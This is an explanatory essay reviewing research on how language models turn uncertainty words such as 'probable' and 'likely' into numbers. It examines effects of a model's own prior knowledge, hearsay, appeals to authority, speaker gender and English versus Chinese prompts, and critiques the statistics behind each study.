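Belém and colleagues next used statements that a reader could check. They wrote a true and a false statement from each of 30 easy trivia questions, such as that *The Scream* is the best-known painting by Edvard Munch (true) or by Jackson Pollock (false). The question was still what the speaker believed. If Gary thinks it probable that Pollock painted *The Scream*, he is wrong, but his "probable" should still mean roughly what it means in other statements.

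On these statements, a new group of 89 people scored on average only 0.9 points lower than the first group had on the uncheckable ones, while the models' scores fell by an average of 4.3 points. In the six models that had agreed best with people, the average reading was 7.0 points lower for false statements than for true ones, a much larger difference than people showed. This is the prior-knowledge effect, in which a model's own assessment of a statement affects its estimate of what the speaker thinks.

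The effect varied greatly between expressions, so the overall difference of 7.0 points does not apply to every word. Belém and colleagues give a difference of 49.5 points for "possible" and about 5.7 for "uncertain". If the figure for "possible" is an average over the six models (their wording is slightly unclear), it accounts for about half of the overall difference, since 49.5 divided by 14 expressions is 3.5. The model's opinion can affect its answer more when a word's meaning is vague.

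Seven points is also near the low end of what Belém and colleagues measured. With 400 further statements from school science tests, the difference ranged from 5.9 to 17.3 points in all of the ten models except the tiny Gemma model. The main experiment had used only each model's most probable answer. When they included the probabilities of other answers, the difference was 11.4 points for GPT-4o, 11.7 for GPT-4 and 27.9 for GPT-3.5. These models are old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

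They also checked that the models held these opinions. When asked directly, GPT-4 judged all 30 true trivia statements true and 28 of the 30 false ones false. It answered that it didn't know whether the uncheckable statements were true.

### How prior knowledge can look like respect for expertise

Experts tend to say true things about their own subject, so an experimenter who wants realistic sentences will tend to give them more true statements. Suppose that 80% of the statements attributed to doctors in an experiment are true, but only 50% of those attributed to laypeople. A model with a 7-point prior-knowledge effect would then give the doctors' uncertainty words numbers that are 2.1 points higher on average (0.3 × 7), even if it ignored who was speaking. For GPT-3.5, whose effect is 27.9 points, the difference would be 8.4. Someone who looked only at the averages would wrongly conclude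 that the model defers to doctors.

Giving both speakers the same sentences removes this problem, but another remains because the speaker's profession is itself evidence about whether the statement is true. In one of the solved examples that Belém and colleagues put in their prompts, a man named Cedric is certain that a new treatment will improve a patient's condition. The example doesn't include his profession. If it identified him as the surgeon, the model might give the treatment a higher chance of working, and the prior-knowledge effect could then raise the number it gives to a weaker word such as "probable". The profession would have caused this shift by changing the model's estimate that the treatment works, even if the model had learned nothing about how surgeons talk.

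The same effect can hide a speaker's expertise. In an example from June 2024, Belém and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two short texts, both about a team of scientists who found something "probable". When the finding was that human activity is the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" this in a "comprehensive" study. When the finding was that early vaccination raises the chance of autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link".

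Belém and colleagues treat the difference as a failure to separate the scientists' uncertainty from the model's own. The two headlines are indeed inconsistent as descriptions of what the texts reported. But a headline also influences what the public thinks of a claim, so an editor who knew that the vaccine claim was false might have toned down the headline on purpose, or refused to run it. This example is therefore weaker evidence than the numerical experiment, in which the prompt asked explicitly for the speaker's perspective.

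### Hearsay and appeals to authority

Current models respond to how a prompt attributes a claim. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured how much new information changed a model's probability depending on whether the prompt presented it as knowledge or as something a person had said. Each item included a brief description of a scene and a statement about it. Human writers had added two sentences, one meant to make the statement more likely and one meant to make it less likely.

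Jhang asked for the probability without the extra sentence and then, in separate queries, with it. The sentence followed either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The main measure was the average number of points the model's probability moved in the direction the writer had intended. The tests covered 15 configurations, each a combination of model, settings and access method, with 120 or 240 scenes per configuration.

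The extra sentence moved the probability by 16 to 29 points when the prompt presented it as something learned. When the prompt introduced it with "Someone said that", the probability moved significantly less in 13 of the 15 configurations, with reductions of 2.0 to 8.9 points. The table shows five of these configurations and how often the probability moved the wrong way.

| Model | Average movement, "learned" | Average movement, "someone said" | Wrong-way moves, "learned" | Wrong-way moves, "someone said" |
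|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.3 | 19.9 | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 18.9 | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | 28.3 | 24.2 | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 16.7 | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.3% | 22.1% |

The difference of 0.9 points for gpt-oss-120b was not significant. Jhang had decided in advance that 5 points was the smallest difference of interest. The evidence supported a true difference above 5 points in only one configuration, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, where the difference was 8.9 points.

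Lower trust in hearsay would make the models' moves smaller but wouldn't reverse them, so the increase in wrong-way moves suggests another effect as well. In one item about two college football players, the extra sentence was that the players are all ten years old. A Gemma model cut its probability from 80 to 0 when the prompt presented this as something learned, but raised it to 100 when "someone" had said it. Jhang suggests that the model may take "someone said" as a hint that the person relaying the claim doesn't fully believe it, as is often the case in conversation, or may start to reason about the conversation instead of the scene.

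The experiment concerns belief and doesn't vary any uncertainty words. It also can't show how much a speaker's expertise matters, because it compares a claim from an anonymous "someone" with a fact the prompt presents as true. A doctor and a cousin would both fall on the "someone said" side. It does suggest that who said something can change a current model's probabilities by several points. If the model's trust in the speaker also affects its answers about what a word means, a shift of that size between a doctor and a cousin would not be surprising.

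*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) tests how the phrasing of a false claim, including an appeal to authority, affects whether a language model is persuaded by it. The researchers took 3,462 facts, replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, and phrased each false claim in 19 ways. One phrasing cited an authority ("According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London"), another reported a belief ("My brother believes the capital of France is London"), and a third passed on hearsay. They counted a model as persuaded only if it affirmed the false answer and denied the true one. They excluded facts the model had not already known.

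Across 16 open models, appeals to authority ranked significantly above chance in persuasiveness, and reports of someone's belief ranked significantly below. Hearsay did not differ significantly from chance. Claims containing a weak word such as "might" were also less persuasive, so expressed uncertainty had some effect on the models.

Other results make it doubtful that the models weigh the competence of the source. Talking to the model as if to a child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London") was also among the most persuasive phrasings, as were commands to remember the false claim, though neither gives a better reason to believe it. The belief report also differs from the appeal to authority in more than the source, because "believes" already signals that the speaker could be wrong. The outcome measured is again whether the model accepts a claim, and a model could accept the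 Factbook's claim over a brother's while still assigning 70 to "probably" from both.

Jhang summarises two other studies of trust. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) found that models defer more readily to an earlier answer when it is labelled "human expert". Ashkinaze and colleagues (2026) found that models could barely tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. If that holds for people as well as publications, a famous doctor might get more deference than an equally good but obscure one.

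### Telling the model to be a doctor

Giving the model a professional role changes who interprets the word rather than who says it. A model might read "likely" as 75 when playing a doctor and 65 when playing a patient because it is imitating how differently the two groups understand the word. We couldn't tell from those numbers what number the model gives a doctor's "likely" when it answers as itself.

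Such roles can change how models express confidence, as Ulmer and colleagues found with imagined bosses and interrogators. But they don't always affect numerical judgements much. Jhang cites work by Kamath and colleagues (2026), who compared people's probabilities for everyday inferences with those of eight reasoning models. The models' probabilities tended towards the ends of the scale, and giving the models a persona made little difference.

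### Tact, and the numbers doctors and patients have in mind

According to Belém and colleagues, the listener's perception of the speaker and the severity of the event both influence how people interpret uncertainty words. They cite Brun and Teigen (1988) and Juanchich and Sirota (2013), among others, for such effects of context, but say their own experiment didn't explore them.

Tact is the influence most relevant to doctors. In an experiment by Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), people took "possible" to mean a higher chance of deafness than of insomnia. Ulmer and colleagues connect this result with politeness, because speakers soften serious news and listeners allow for the softening. On this account, the patient thinks the doctor would have said "possible" even if she had thought deafness quite likely, so the patient assumes a higher probability. Because the patient is estimating what the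 doctor believes, the adjustment is part of interpreting her words rather than judging her reliability.

Suppose a doctor tells colleagues that a complication is "possible" only when she puts the chance at about 40%, but uses the same word with patients at both 40% and 70%. If the two cases are equally common, a patient should read her "possible" as 55% and a colleague should read it as 40%, even though her profession and expertise are the same in both conversations. The prompt "a doctor says deafness is possible" doesn't specify the listener, so a model's number has to depend on an assumption about who that is.

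Severity and tact are also easy to confuse, because the news that people soften is usually bad. Listeners could assign a higher probability to deafness because the prospect alarms them, without considering whether the doctor is being tactful. An experimenter could separate the two by keeping the disease the same and changing whether the doctor has a reason to be gentle, for instance by having her write a note for the patient's file instead of speaking to the patient.

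Differences in how common events are can also distort the comparison, for both people and models. Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019), in *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*, cite an example from Wallsten and colleagues (1986), who predicted that people would give "likely" a higher number for rain in England in June than for rain in Spain. Weber and Hilton (1990) confirmed that expectations about how common an event is affect how people interpret these words, and found that the event's severity and emotional tone can too. Doctors and laypeople typically talk about different events, so a comparison between a doctor's "likely" about an infection and a gardener's "likely" about the weather would be hard to interpret even with human respondents.

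Researchers have also asked whether professionals and the public attach different numbers to the same words. Mosteller and Youtz's averages, drawn partly from physicians and partly from students, suggest only modest differences for most expressions. However, *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites Jackson and colleagues (2025) as finding substantial differences in how expert panels and the public interpret probabilities. Both may be right, since the groups' averages could be similar for common words and still differ widely for particular ones.

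*Consistent but Miscalibrated* also gives an example of a misunderstanding between experts and the public that involved no uncertainty word. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in Group 1, its category for substances that cause cancer. The classification is based on whether something can cause cancer, not how much it raises the risk, but many people thought it described the size of the danger.

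These comparisons show how doctors and patients interpret a word, not how listeners interpret it when a doctor says it. They are still relevant because a doctor who reads "likely" as 60% may well mean about 60% when she says it. A model with reliable figures for doctors could use them to interpret a doctor's words.

The benchmarks in common use don't measure whether models account for the speaker's profession or expertise. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) compares models with a single table of human numbers, a weighted average of several older studies with weights based partly on their prominence. Such a table gives "likely" the same value regardless of who says or hears it. If doctors mean 60% by "likely" and patients take it to mean 75%, a model that answers 75% might agree well with the public but misreport what a doctor meant.

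## The gender of the person in the sentence

One published experiment varies gender, though none isolates the speaker's profession. Tang and colleagues asked language models to put numbers on uncertainty words in the same sentences about "him" and about "her", and found almost no difference. Kejriwal later wrote that the numbers often became more rigid when "he" changed to "she", but the published comparison does not clearly support this claim. The comparison also varies the gender of the person the sentence is about, who is never the person saying "probably".

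### Ten habits, his and hers

Tang and colleagues wrote ten short templates about a woman's habits, such as taking the bus to work, ordering the same dish at a restaurant, reading before bed and baking a cake for birthdays. They made a second set by changing only "she" to "he". They then filled the blanks with each of the 17 phrases from the Illinois survey, which made 340 prompts for each model. They corrected the grammar by hand for phrases such as "better than even", which don't fit into a sentence like "She takes the bus." They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models from Meta.

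As in their other prompts, the researchers asked for the model's own opinion. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to zero. A model then gives its most probable answer, so repeating the question would add little. They therefore had ten numbers for each word and pronoun, one per habit.

The researchers compared each model's ten "he" numbers with its ten "she" numbers, word by word. They single out only one difference, for "probably" in GPT-4, and it is borderline.

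### The borderline result for "probably"

In the 2024 preprint, the Mann-Whitney count for "probably" is 71 out of 100 possible pairings, with a p-value of 0.07 and a median difference of zero. In the 2026 journal version in *npj Complexity*, Tang and colleagues switched to the Brunner-Munzel test and report an estimate of 0.71, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.93 and a p-value of 0.059. The 0.71 matches the earlier count divided by 100, so the second analysis looks like a reanalysis of the same result, not a replication.

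The medians can be equal even when one pronoun's numbers tend to be higher. For example, a model might answer 75 to all ten sentences with one pronoun, and with the other answer 75 six times and 70 four times. Both medians are 75, but the first pronoun's number is higher in 40 of the 100 pairings and tied in the other 60. Counting each tie as half gives 0.70. Something like this probably happened with GPT-4. If all 20 of its numbers had been different, a count of 71 would have given a p-value of about 0.12. The actual p-value was lower, which suggests that many of the numbers were tied.

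The interval runs from no difference at all to a very consistent one, which is typical of samples this small. The more serious problem is that "probably" was one of 17 words. In their charts, Tang and colleagues mark results as significant from the 10% level upwards. At that level, a test has one chance in ten of a false alarm when the pronoun makes no difference. The chance that 17 independent tests produce no false alarm is 0.9 multiplied by itself 17 times, or about 0.17. The chance of at least one is therefore

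1 − 0.9¹⁷ ≈ 0.83.

One borderline word, "probably", is roughly what one would expect if the pronoun had no effect. Testing 17 words on two GPT models takes 34 tests, which would produce 3.4 false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction would keep the overall risk of a false alarm across the 17 words at 5% by dividing 0.05 by 17, so any single word would need a p-value below about 0.003. The p-value for "probably" is 20 times that.

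The 83% assumes that the tests are independent, but they are not quite, because the same ten habits appear with every word and an oddity in one sentence can affect several results. Ties also make false alarms rarer than the nominal one in ten, since the test cannot find a difference if, for example, a model answers 90 to all 20 sentences. Both effects reduce the 83% by an unknown amount. Whatever the correct figure, the case for a real effect is also weaker because Tang and colleagues report no significant difference between "he" and "she" for "probable" and "likely", which mean nearly the same as "probably".

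None of this proves that the pronoun has no effect. Ten sentences are few, and the tests ignore the fact that each "she" sentence has an exact "he" partner. Suppose a model gave "she" exactly 5 points more than "he" for every habit, and its numbers for "he" ranged from 50 to 95 depending on the habit. A test that compares the numbers as two unpaired groups would put this consistent effect at about 0.6, with a p-value near 0.5, because the numbers vary much more between habits than between pronouns. Comparing the sentences pair by pair would show ten differences in the same direction, which would happen by chance only about twice in a thousand tries.

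A pooled comparison can also hide effects that cancel out. A model might rate women as more likely to bake cakes and men as more likely to listen to the news on the morning drive. The "she" number would then be higher for one sentence and lower for the other, and the two medians might not change. This can't have happened for words where a model gives the same number in all 20 sentences. For the other words, only comparing the individual pairs would show whether it did.

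### Did "she" make the numbers more rigid?

In his February 2026 article, Kejriwal writes that the estimates "often became more rigid" when a prompt changed from "he" to "she", meaning that they varied less from sentence to sentence.

Tang and colleagues report in their preprint that the GPT models' numbers for the gendered sentences varied less than people's, and that for words such as "highly unlikely", "improbable" and "highly likely" they were sometimes all the same. This finding covers the gendered sentences as a group, including those with "he". The human spread also reflects disagreement among people, which a single model can't show.

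The tests comparing "he" with "she" can't provide the missing evidence, because they compare how high the numbers are, not how widely they spread. Suppose "he" produced 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80, and "she" produced 70 five times. The numbers for "she" would be more rigid, yet of the 25 pairings, "she" would be higher in 10, lower in 10 and tied in 5, giving a Brunner-Munzel estimate of 0.5. A non-significant result is therefore not evidence against Kejriwal's claim, nor would a significant one have been evidence for it.

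Detecting a difference in spread would require its own test, which would be weak with only ten numbers per pronoun. Under the usual textbook assumptions, one standard deviation must be about twice the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Testing 17 words would also bring back the problem of false alarms.

The preprint's box plots show the spread for each pronoun, and Kejriwal may have had them in mind. The box in a box plot covers the middle half of the numbers, and Tang and colleagues left outliers off their plots. With ten numbers, this kind of plot can exaggerate small differences. If a model answers 90 eight times and 80 twice, the middle half is all 90s, the two 80s count as outliers, and the chart shows a single line. If it answers 90 seven times and 80 three times, the usual method produces a visible box. A single answer could therefore make the numbers for one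 pronoun look as if they don't vary at all, while those for the other do.

Tang and colleagues also describe their gender results in ways that are hard to reconcile. In the introduction, they write that all the models diverged more from people in gendered contexts, which they take as a sign of a gap in how models process gender. In the results, the differences from human numbers are similar for gendered and neutral sentences. In the discussion, they call the divergence "minimal" for most words.

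Part of the contradiction may come from how KL divergence works. If all of a model's answers fall in the bin that 30% of people chose, the model's divergence from people is log(1/0.3), or about 1.2, even if that bin is the most popular one and the model's median is exactly right. Answers that collapse to one value can therefore have a higher divergence without being higher or lower themselves. A reader of the introduction could easily mistake this higher divergence for a gender bias.

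### Habits and airfields

The narrow spread in the gendered sentences also has an explanation that doesn't involve gender, which is that their topics vary less. In the preprint, all ten gendered templates describe personal habits, and most are ordinary things that a stranger might or might not do. The 15 neutral templates cover a wider mix of topics, including a film festival, a computer that breaks down at a bad moment, rain after a weather forecast, a restaurant that is the cheapest option and a theory that is the only explanation for a phenomenon.

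The neutral sentences differ in plausibility even without an uncertainty word. Concerts sell out fairly often, but a theory is rarely the only possible explanation. The prompt asked what the model itself thought, and models let their own opinion of a statement affect their numbers, so one would expect the neutral sentences to produce a wider spread. Ten sentences about similarly plausible habits would produce a narrow spread whether the subject was "she", "he" or "my neighbour".

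The journal's Methods describe the gendered condition as a pronoun swap, so the "he" and "she" sentences are otherwise identical. Gendered and neutral sentences can't be compared as cleanly, at least with the preprint's templates, because most of the neutral ones have no person whose pronoun could be swapped. Only two have people as their subject, and in both the subject is "they".

The clearest differences Tang and colleagues found in this part of the study are between "he" sentences and neutral ones. In GPT-3.5, the medians differed by 4 points for "almost no chance" and by 5 for "little chance", both with p-values of about 0.01 or less. But the "he" sentences describe habits, while the neutral ones describe things like festivals and airfields, so the differences may come from the subject matter. To attribute them to the pronoun, one would have to test the same ten habits with a neutral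 subject.

Models also give rigid numbers in tests that don't compare genders. Belém and colleagues measured the width of the middle half of each model's answers, first at temperature zero and then with the probabilities of the model's other possible answers included. For GPT-4 and the larger Llama 3, the width grew by between 0 and 1.2 points on average, so these models rarely put much probability on another number. For GPT-4o it grew by 35 points. This rigidity seems to depend heavily on the model and the settings, and a researcher would have to account for it before attributing any rigidity to the word "she".

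### What a pronoun can tell a model about the facts

The habits in this experiment have little to do with gender, except perhaps the birthday cakes. With other statements, changing "he" to "she" could easily change a model's number, because models associate some activities more with men or with women. Vitali and Banaji (2026) measured such associations in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, but their prompts asked for probabilities directly, so their results are evidence about gender and probability judgement, not about how a model interprets an uncertainty word.

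GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered a puzzle that Cao and colleagues had put to people in 2019. A man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and the models had to guess who did which job. GPT-4o typically put the chance that the man was the doctor at 73%, and Claude at about 67%. The models then guessed again after being told that the man, or in other sessions the woman, had recently performed surgery. They also estimated what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery.

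Bayes' rule determines how these answers should relate to each other. The table starts from GPT-4o's 73% and the illustrative assumption that half of all doctors perform surgery.

| Share of nurses who perform surgery | Chance that the man is the doctor, if he operated | Chance that the woman is the doctor, if she operated |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 96% | 79% |
| 10% | 93% | 65% |
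| 50% | 73% | 27% |

The initial belief about men and women has a large effect on the final answer if surgery is weak evidence of being a doctor, but no effect if only doctors operate. In at least 99% of sessions, the models estimated that 0% of nurses perform surgery, which puts them in the first row. Their final answers were close to 100% for either sex, though not always as close as their own estimates implied.

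A sentence such as "She is probably the surgeon" is more like the lower rows, because "probably" is weak evidence. A model that interprets the word the same way for everybody could still give a lower number for "she" than for "he", because it estimates that most surgeons are men. An experiment on pronouns that used jobs instead of habits could therefore produce large shifts that provide no information about the meaning of "probably".

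Vitali and Banaji were mainly interested in their second study, in which each model first solved a similar puzzle about a pilot and a flight attendant. After some unrelated questions, the model read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and about a Person X who said the man was more likely to be a doctor. It then rated Person X's statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. People's median ratings were 3 or 4, which is slightly harsh. GPT-4o's median was 2 on every scale and Claude's was 1. Claude gave the lowest possible rating for fairness and justness in all 840 sessions.

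The researchers call this hypocrisy, because the models used gender in their own estimates and then marked a person down for doing the same. The charge is weaker than it sounds, because a low mark for accuracy follows from the models' own numbers. If a model's estimates rule out a nurse ever operating, it should conclude that both people in the story are doctors, which makes Person X wrong. The marks for fairness are harder to explain this way, and so are the results of a pilot study in which the models divided up imaginary money. Claude gave Person X nothing for favouring the man and 15 cents for calling the two equally likely, while GPT-4o gave 14 and 15 cents.

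The models also gave responses condemning Person X for comparable remarks about butchers, firefighters and construction workers. Many people who aren't construction workers have poured concrete, so the belief about nurses can't justify their responses about construction workers. People disapproved less of the remarks about these trades than of those about doctors, and their disapproval wasn't statistically significant for construction workers.

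These findings mostly affect how researchers should ask about uncertainty words. Models that react this strongly to an open comparison of men and women may answer cautiously if a prompt asks whether Maria's "probably" means as much as Mark's. Tang and colleagues avoided this because each of their prompts contained only one pronoun and didn't suggest that the topic was gender. The order of questions can also matter. When Vitali and Banaji asked Claude about doctors and nurses in general before asking about the two people, its final answer was 100% in all 210 sessions, for both women and men, even at a temperature of 1. With the questions in a different order, its median answer was 95%.

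### How people respond to hedging by women and men

Psychologists have studied for decades whether listeners treat a woman's hedges differently from a man's. In *Gender, Language, and Influence*, Carli (1990) had pairs of people discuss a topic they disagreed on. Women spoke more tentatively than men, but only when their partner was a man. Women who spoke tentatively had more influence on men, and less on other women, than women who did not. Tentative speech made no difference to men's influence.

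The people in those conversations chose their own words, so the tentative women may have differed from the others in more than their wording. In a second experiment, Carli had 120 people listen to a recording of the same persuasive message, spoken by a man or a woman in either a tentative or an assertive version. Again, the tentative woman persuaded male listeners better than the assertive woman did, and female listeners worse, while the man was equally persuasive either way.

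If the numbers people give to uncertainty words follow a similar pattern, an ordinary survey could miss it. Suppose male respondents put a woman's "probably" 5 points above a man's, and female respondents put it 5 points below. A survey with equal numbers of each would show no average effect of the speaker's gender, even though every respondent showed one. A model that matched the survey's averages would look unbiased but would not match any respondent's answers.

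But this is a guess, because Carli measured influence. A listener can understand that a woman means 70% and still not be persuaded, or agree with her because he likes her manner. Tentative speech in this research also covers much more than words for likelihood, including disclaimers such as "I'm no expert" and questions added to the end of a sentence, such as "isn't it?"

Bradley (1981), in *The Folk-Linguistics of Women's Speech*, found that participants in group discussions saw women who used disclaimers and tag questions as less knowledgeable and intelligent, but did not judge men as harshly for using them. This is closer to the kind of prejudice a model could pick up from text, but it too concerns the speaker's credibility and does not show what number listeners thought she had in mind.

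Women hedge slightly more than men on average. Leaper and Robnett (2011) pooled 29 studies of tentative language and found a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. If tentativeness follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen woman is more tentative than a randomly chosen man about 56% of the time. This difference concerns only how often people hedge.

None of these studies asked listeners what percentage a speaker meant.

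### Bonnie's "probable" and Gary's

Belém and colleagues asked both people and models what a named speaker believed, so their data may already contain the numbers given for female and for male speakers. They took the names from a random name generator, half of them female and half male. The paper mentions 32 names but lists 30, 15 of each. They report their main results by model, by expression and by whether the statement was true, but don't compare female and male names there. Their code and data are public, so anybody could make the comparison if the files record which name went with which answer.

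On the statements that nobody could check, 94 people each judged every expression twice, giving 188 answers per expression, about 94 for each gender. If the answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, that is enough to estimate a gender difference to within about 4 points for a single expression. Pooling all 14 expressions would narrow the margin to about 1 point, or somewhat more after accounting for each person having answered 28 times. For each model there are 840 sentences, about 30 per gender for each expression, three times as many as Tang and colleagues had.

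The comparison would still need care because names such as Ethel and Joey suggest an age as well as a gender. Each person also saw a given statement with only one name, so there are no exact pairs. Some statements are about the speaker, such as one in which the speaker thinks it probable that she will be offered a promotion this fall. A lower number for Bonnie than for Gary could then reflect a belief about who gets promoted. Statements about the temperature in the office or the vegetarian options at a barbecue don't have this problem, so a reanalysis could start with those.

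## English and Chinese prompts

When Tang and colleagues prompted the same GPT models in English and in Chinese, the medians for some phrases differed by 10 or 15 points, and the median for "we doubt" differed by as much as 65. No differences were this large in their gender comparison. The difference for "we doubt" is probably due to translation, because the usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect".

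### Fifteen sentences in two languages

Tang and colleagues translated their 15 neutral templates into Chinese by hand. With 17 uncertainty words, this gave 255 prompts in each language. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered both sets, while ERNIE-4.0, a model from the Chinese company Baidu trained mostly on Chinese text, answered only the Chinese set. The prompts again asked for the model's own opinion, once per sentence, so each comparison is between two sets of 15 numbers.

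The preprint gives detailed figures for three phrases whose answers differed between the languages. The counts in the table are the number of pairings, out of 225 possible, in which the English answer was higher, with each tie counted as half.

| Phrase | GPT-3.5, median difference | GPT-3.5, count | GPT-4, median difference | GPT-4, count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly likely | 10 | 184 | 10 | 195 |
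| Very good chance | 15 | 163.5 | 10 | 187.5 |
| We doubt | 65 | 15.5 | 40 | 14 |

The preprint gives the size of each gap but not which language had the higher number. For "we doubt" in GPT-4, the direction can be worked out. The median in the Illinois student survey was 20, and GPT-4's English median was 10 points away from it, at either 10 or 30. The Chinese median was 40 points from the English one, and since the scale doesn't go below zero, it must have been higher, at 50 or 70. A low count therefore goes with a lower number in English than in Chinese, so the high counts for the other two phrases mean that both models gave them higher numbers in English.

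Chance is a poor explanation for the drop in "highly likely", so something about the Chinese prompts did change the models' answers. Without allowing for ties, a count of 184 has a p-value of about 0.003 and a count of 195 has one below 0.001. Allowing for ties would strengthen the result. These p-values roughly meet the threshold set by a strict correction for testing 17 words, which the borderline result for "probably" in the gender comparison missed by a wide margin.

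It is harder to tell how widespread the change was, because the preprint describes it in three ways. It reports "only minor differences" between English and Chinese prompts in the introduction, "a more significant divergence" in the discussion, and "little difference" in the limitations. All three could be fair if the numbers for most phrases barely changed and those for a few changed a lot. Even then, the discussion alone would give readers the wrong idea of how much a typical phrase changed.

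### A verb for both doubting and suspecting

The usual dictionary translation of "to doubt" is 怀疑 (*huáiyí*). The verb often means "doubt" when a noun follows it, as in doubting somebody's honesty, but when a whole clause follows, it often means that the speaker suspects the clause is true. For example, someone who notices that a colleague looks pale might say 我怀疑他病了, which means "I suspect he's ill."

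One template states that something is a military airfield. In English, "We doubt it is a military airfield" calls for a low number. The word-for-word Chinese version, 我们怀疑它是军用机场, would normally mean "We suspect it is a military airfield", which calls for a number above 50. A model that understood both sentences perfectly would therefore give them different numbers, and would appear to interpret "doubt" inconsistently.

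The preprint includes the Chinese templates but not the 17 phrases that filled the blanks, so the translation's use of 怀疑 is an inference, though the numbers fit it very well. ERNIE's median for "we doubt" was 40 points from the students' 20, so it must have been 60. The count from the comparison with the students suggests that GPT-4's English median was 30, not 10, which would put its Chinese median at 70. GPT-3.5's two medians were 65 points apart, so one was at most 35 and the other at least 65, and the count shows that the Chinese one was higher. All three models apparently treated the Chinese phrase as evidence that the statement was true.

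A cultural difference in how strongly people express doubt could move the phrase from 20 to 30, but it would hardly make an expression of doubt mean that something is likely. If the prompt used a different translation, such as 不太相信 ("don't really believe"), the high numbers in all three models would have no obvious cause.

The counts do allow for an exception. If GPT-4 had given just one Chinese sentence a lower number than any of the English sentences, that sentence would account for 15 pairings, close to the reported 14. The template about an art exhibition that receives positive reviews is a plausible candidate, since people rarely "suspect" good news. Checking this guess would require the individual answers.

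If the phrase was 怀疑, the 65 and the 40 are not shifts, because the meaning of the sentence changed along with the language. The ambiguity also affects the results for ERNIE, a Chinese model, because "we doubt" was the only one of the 17 phrases with a high KL divergence between ERNIE and the American students. ERNIE's answers in Chinese differed significantly from the students' on 12 phrases, including "we doubt". This is the same number as for GPT-4, an American model, answering in English.

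### What else changed with the language

Apart from "we doubt", the differences the preprint describes in detail are drops of 10 to 15 points for "highly likely" and "very good chance". Much subtler translation choices could produce drops of that size.

The preprint's example of a Chinese prompt lists 可能 as the uncertainty word, but the sentence in the prompt contains 很可能. On its own, 可能 can mean "may", "possibly" or "perhaps". Adding 很 ("very") makes 很可能, a common way of saying "probably" or "very likely". English readers rate "probable" roughly 30 points higher than "possible", so it matters a great deal which of the two Chinese expressions the models were given. The mismatch may be an error in the write-up that didn't affect the experiment, but the preprint has no list of phrases to check it against.

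A translator may also not find a distinct Chinese word for each of the 17 English phrases, which include near-synonyms such as "probable", "likely" and "probably". If 很可能 had to serve for both "probably" and "highly likely", the Chinese number for "highly likely" would fall towards the one for "probably", however well the model understood Chinese. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022), a study of how people in five languages express probabilities, merged phrases in this way. It used the German *unwahrscheinlich* for both "unlikely" and "improbable", and a single Arabic expression for both "probably not" and "improbable". The Illinois students rated "probably not" and "improbable" 15 points apart, so a single translation can't match both ratings.

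"Very good chance" is also hard to translate, because the everyday Chinese word for "chance", 机会, means both "chance" and "opportunity" and sounds odd when the event is unwelcome. One of the templates is about a computer that breaks down when there is an important task to complete. A translator would have to choose between an awkward sentence with 机会 and a more natural one with a word for "likelihood", and a model might give different numbers for the two.

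The instructions also differed. In English, Tang and colleagues asked for a number between 0 and 1 and a short answer. In Chinese, they asked for a number with exactly two decimal places and told the model to give the final answer directly, without intermediate reasoning or repeating the question. A model that answers the English prompt in tenths can give 0.8 or 0.9 but not 0.85, while the Chinese instruction encourages finer steps. This could easily create a 5-point gap between the medians, but rounding alone would not explain a gap of 10 or 15 points.

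The effect on KL divergence could be much larger. If a model answered 0.7 to every English sentence and 0.75 to every Chinese one, the two sets of answers would share no bin, and the divergence would be as high as if the Chinese answers had all been 0.1. Tang and colleagues use high KL values as part of their evidence for a language effect, but some of these values could come from the number format.

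Some of the sentences changed slightly in translation too. "They will launch before us" could be about a rocket or a product, but the Chinese verb 发布 means releasing or publishing something. The people "moving to Spain for the summer" are only spending the summer there in the Chinese version. Even an exact translation can suggest a different setting. The English sentence about weekend crowds at a museum might suggest one in Chicago, and the Chinese sentence one in Shanghai. Since the prompt asks how likely the model thinks the crowds are, the answer could change even if the uncertainty word meant the same in both languages.

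### ERNIE and the GPT models

ERNIE and the GPT models read the same words when they answer identical Chinese prompts, so translation can't create a difference between them in the same way. Tang and colleagues still found significant differences in this comparison and gave them considerable weight. They argue that GPT-3.5 can answer in Chinese, so its disagreement with ERNIE can't be due simply to not understanding the language. They also describe the differences between English and Chinese prompts within the GPT models as minor. Together, these points imply that a model's training text matters more than the prompt's language.

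The preprint describes the gaps between the GPT models and ERNIE as "even larger" than those between English and Chinese. Its examples don't support this in percentage points. The gaps with ERNIE range from 4 to 11.5 points, while the gaps between languages start at 10. The comparison may refer to KL divergence instead.

The table compares the GPT models' medians with ERNIE's. The sizes of the gaps don't show which median is higher, so the directions are inferred from the Mann-Whitney counts.

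| Phrase, in Chinese | GPT-3.5 relative to ERNIE | GPT-4 relative to ERNIE | Gap between the two GPT models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 11.5 lower | 7.5 higher | 19 |
| We believe | 10 lower | 5 higher | 15 |
| Almost no chance | 4 higher | 4 lower | 8 |

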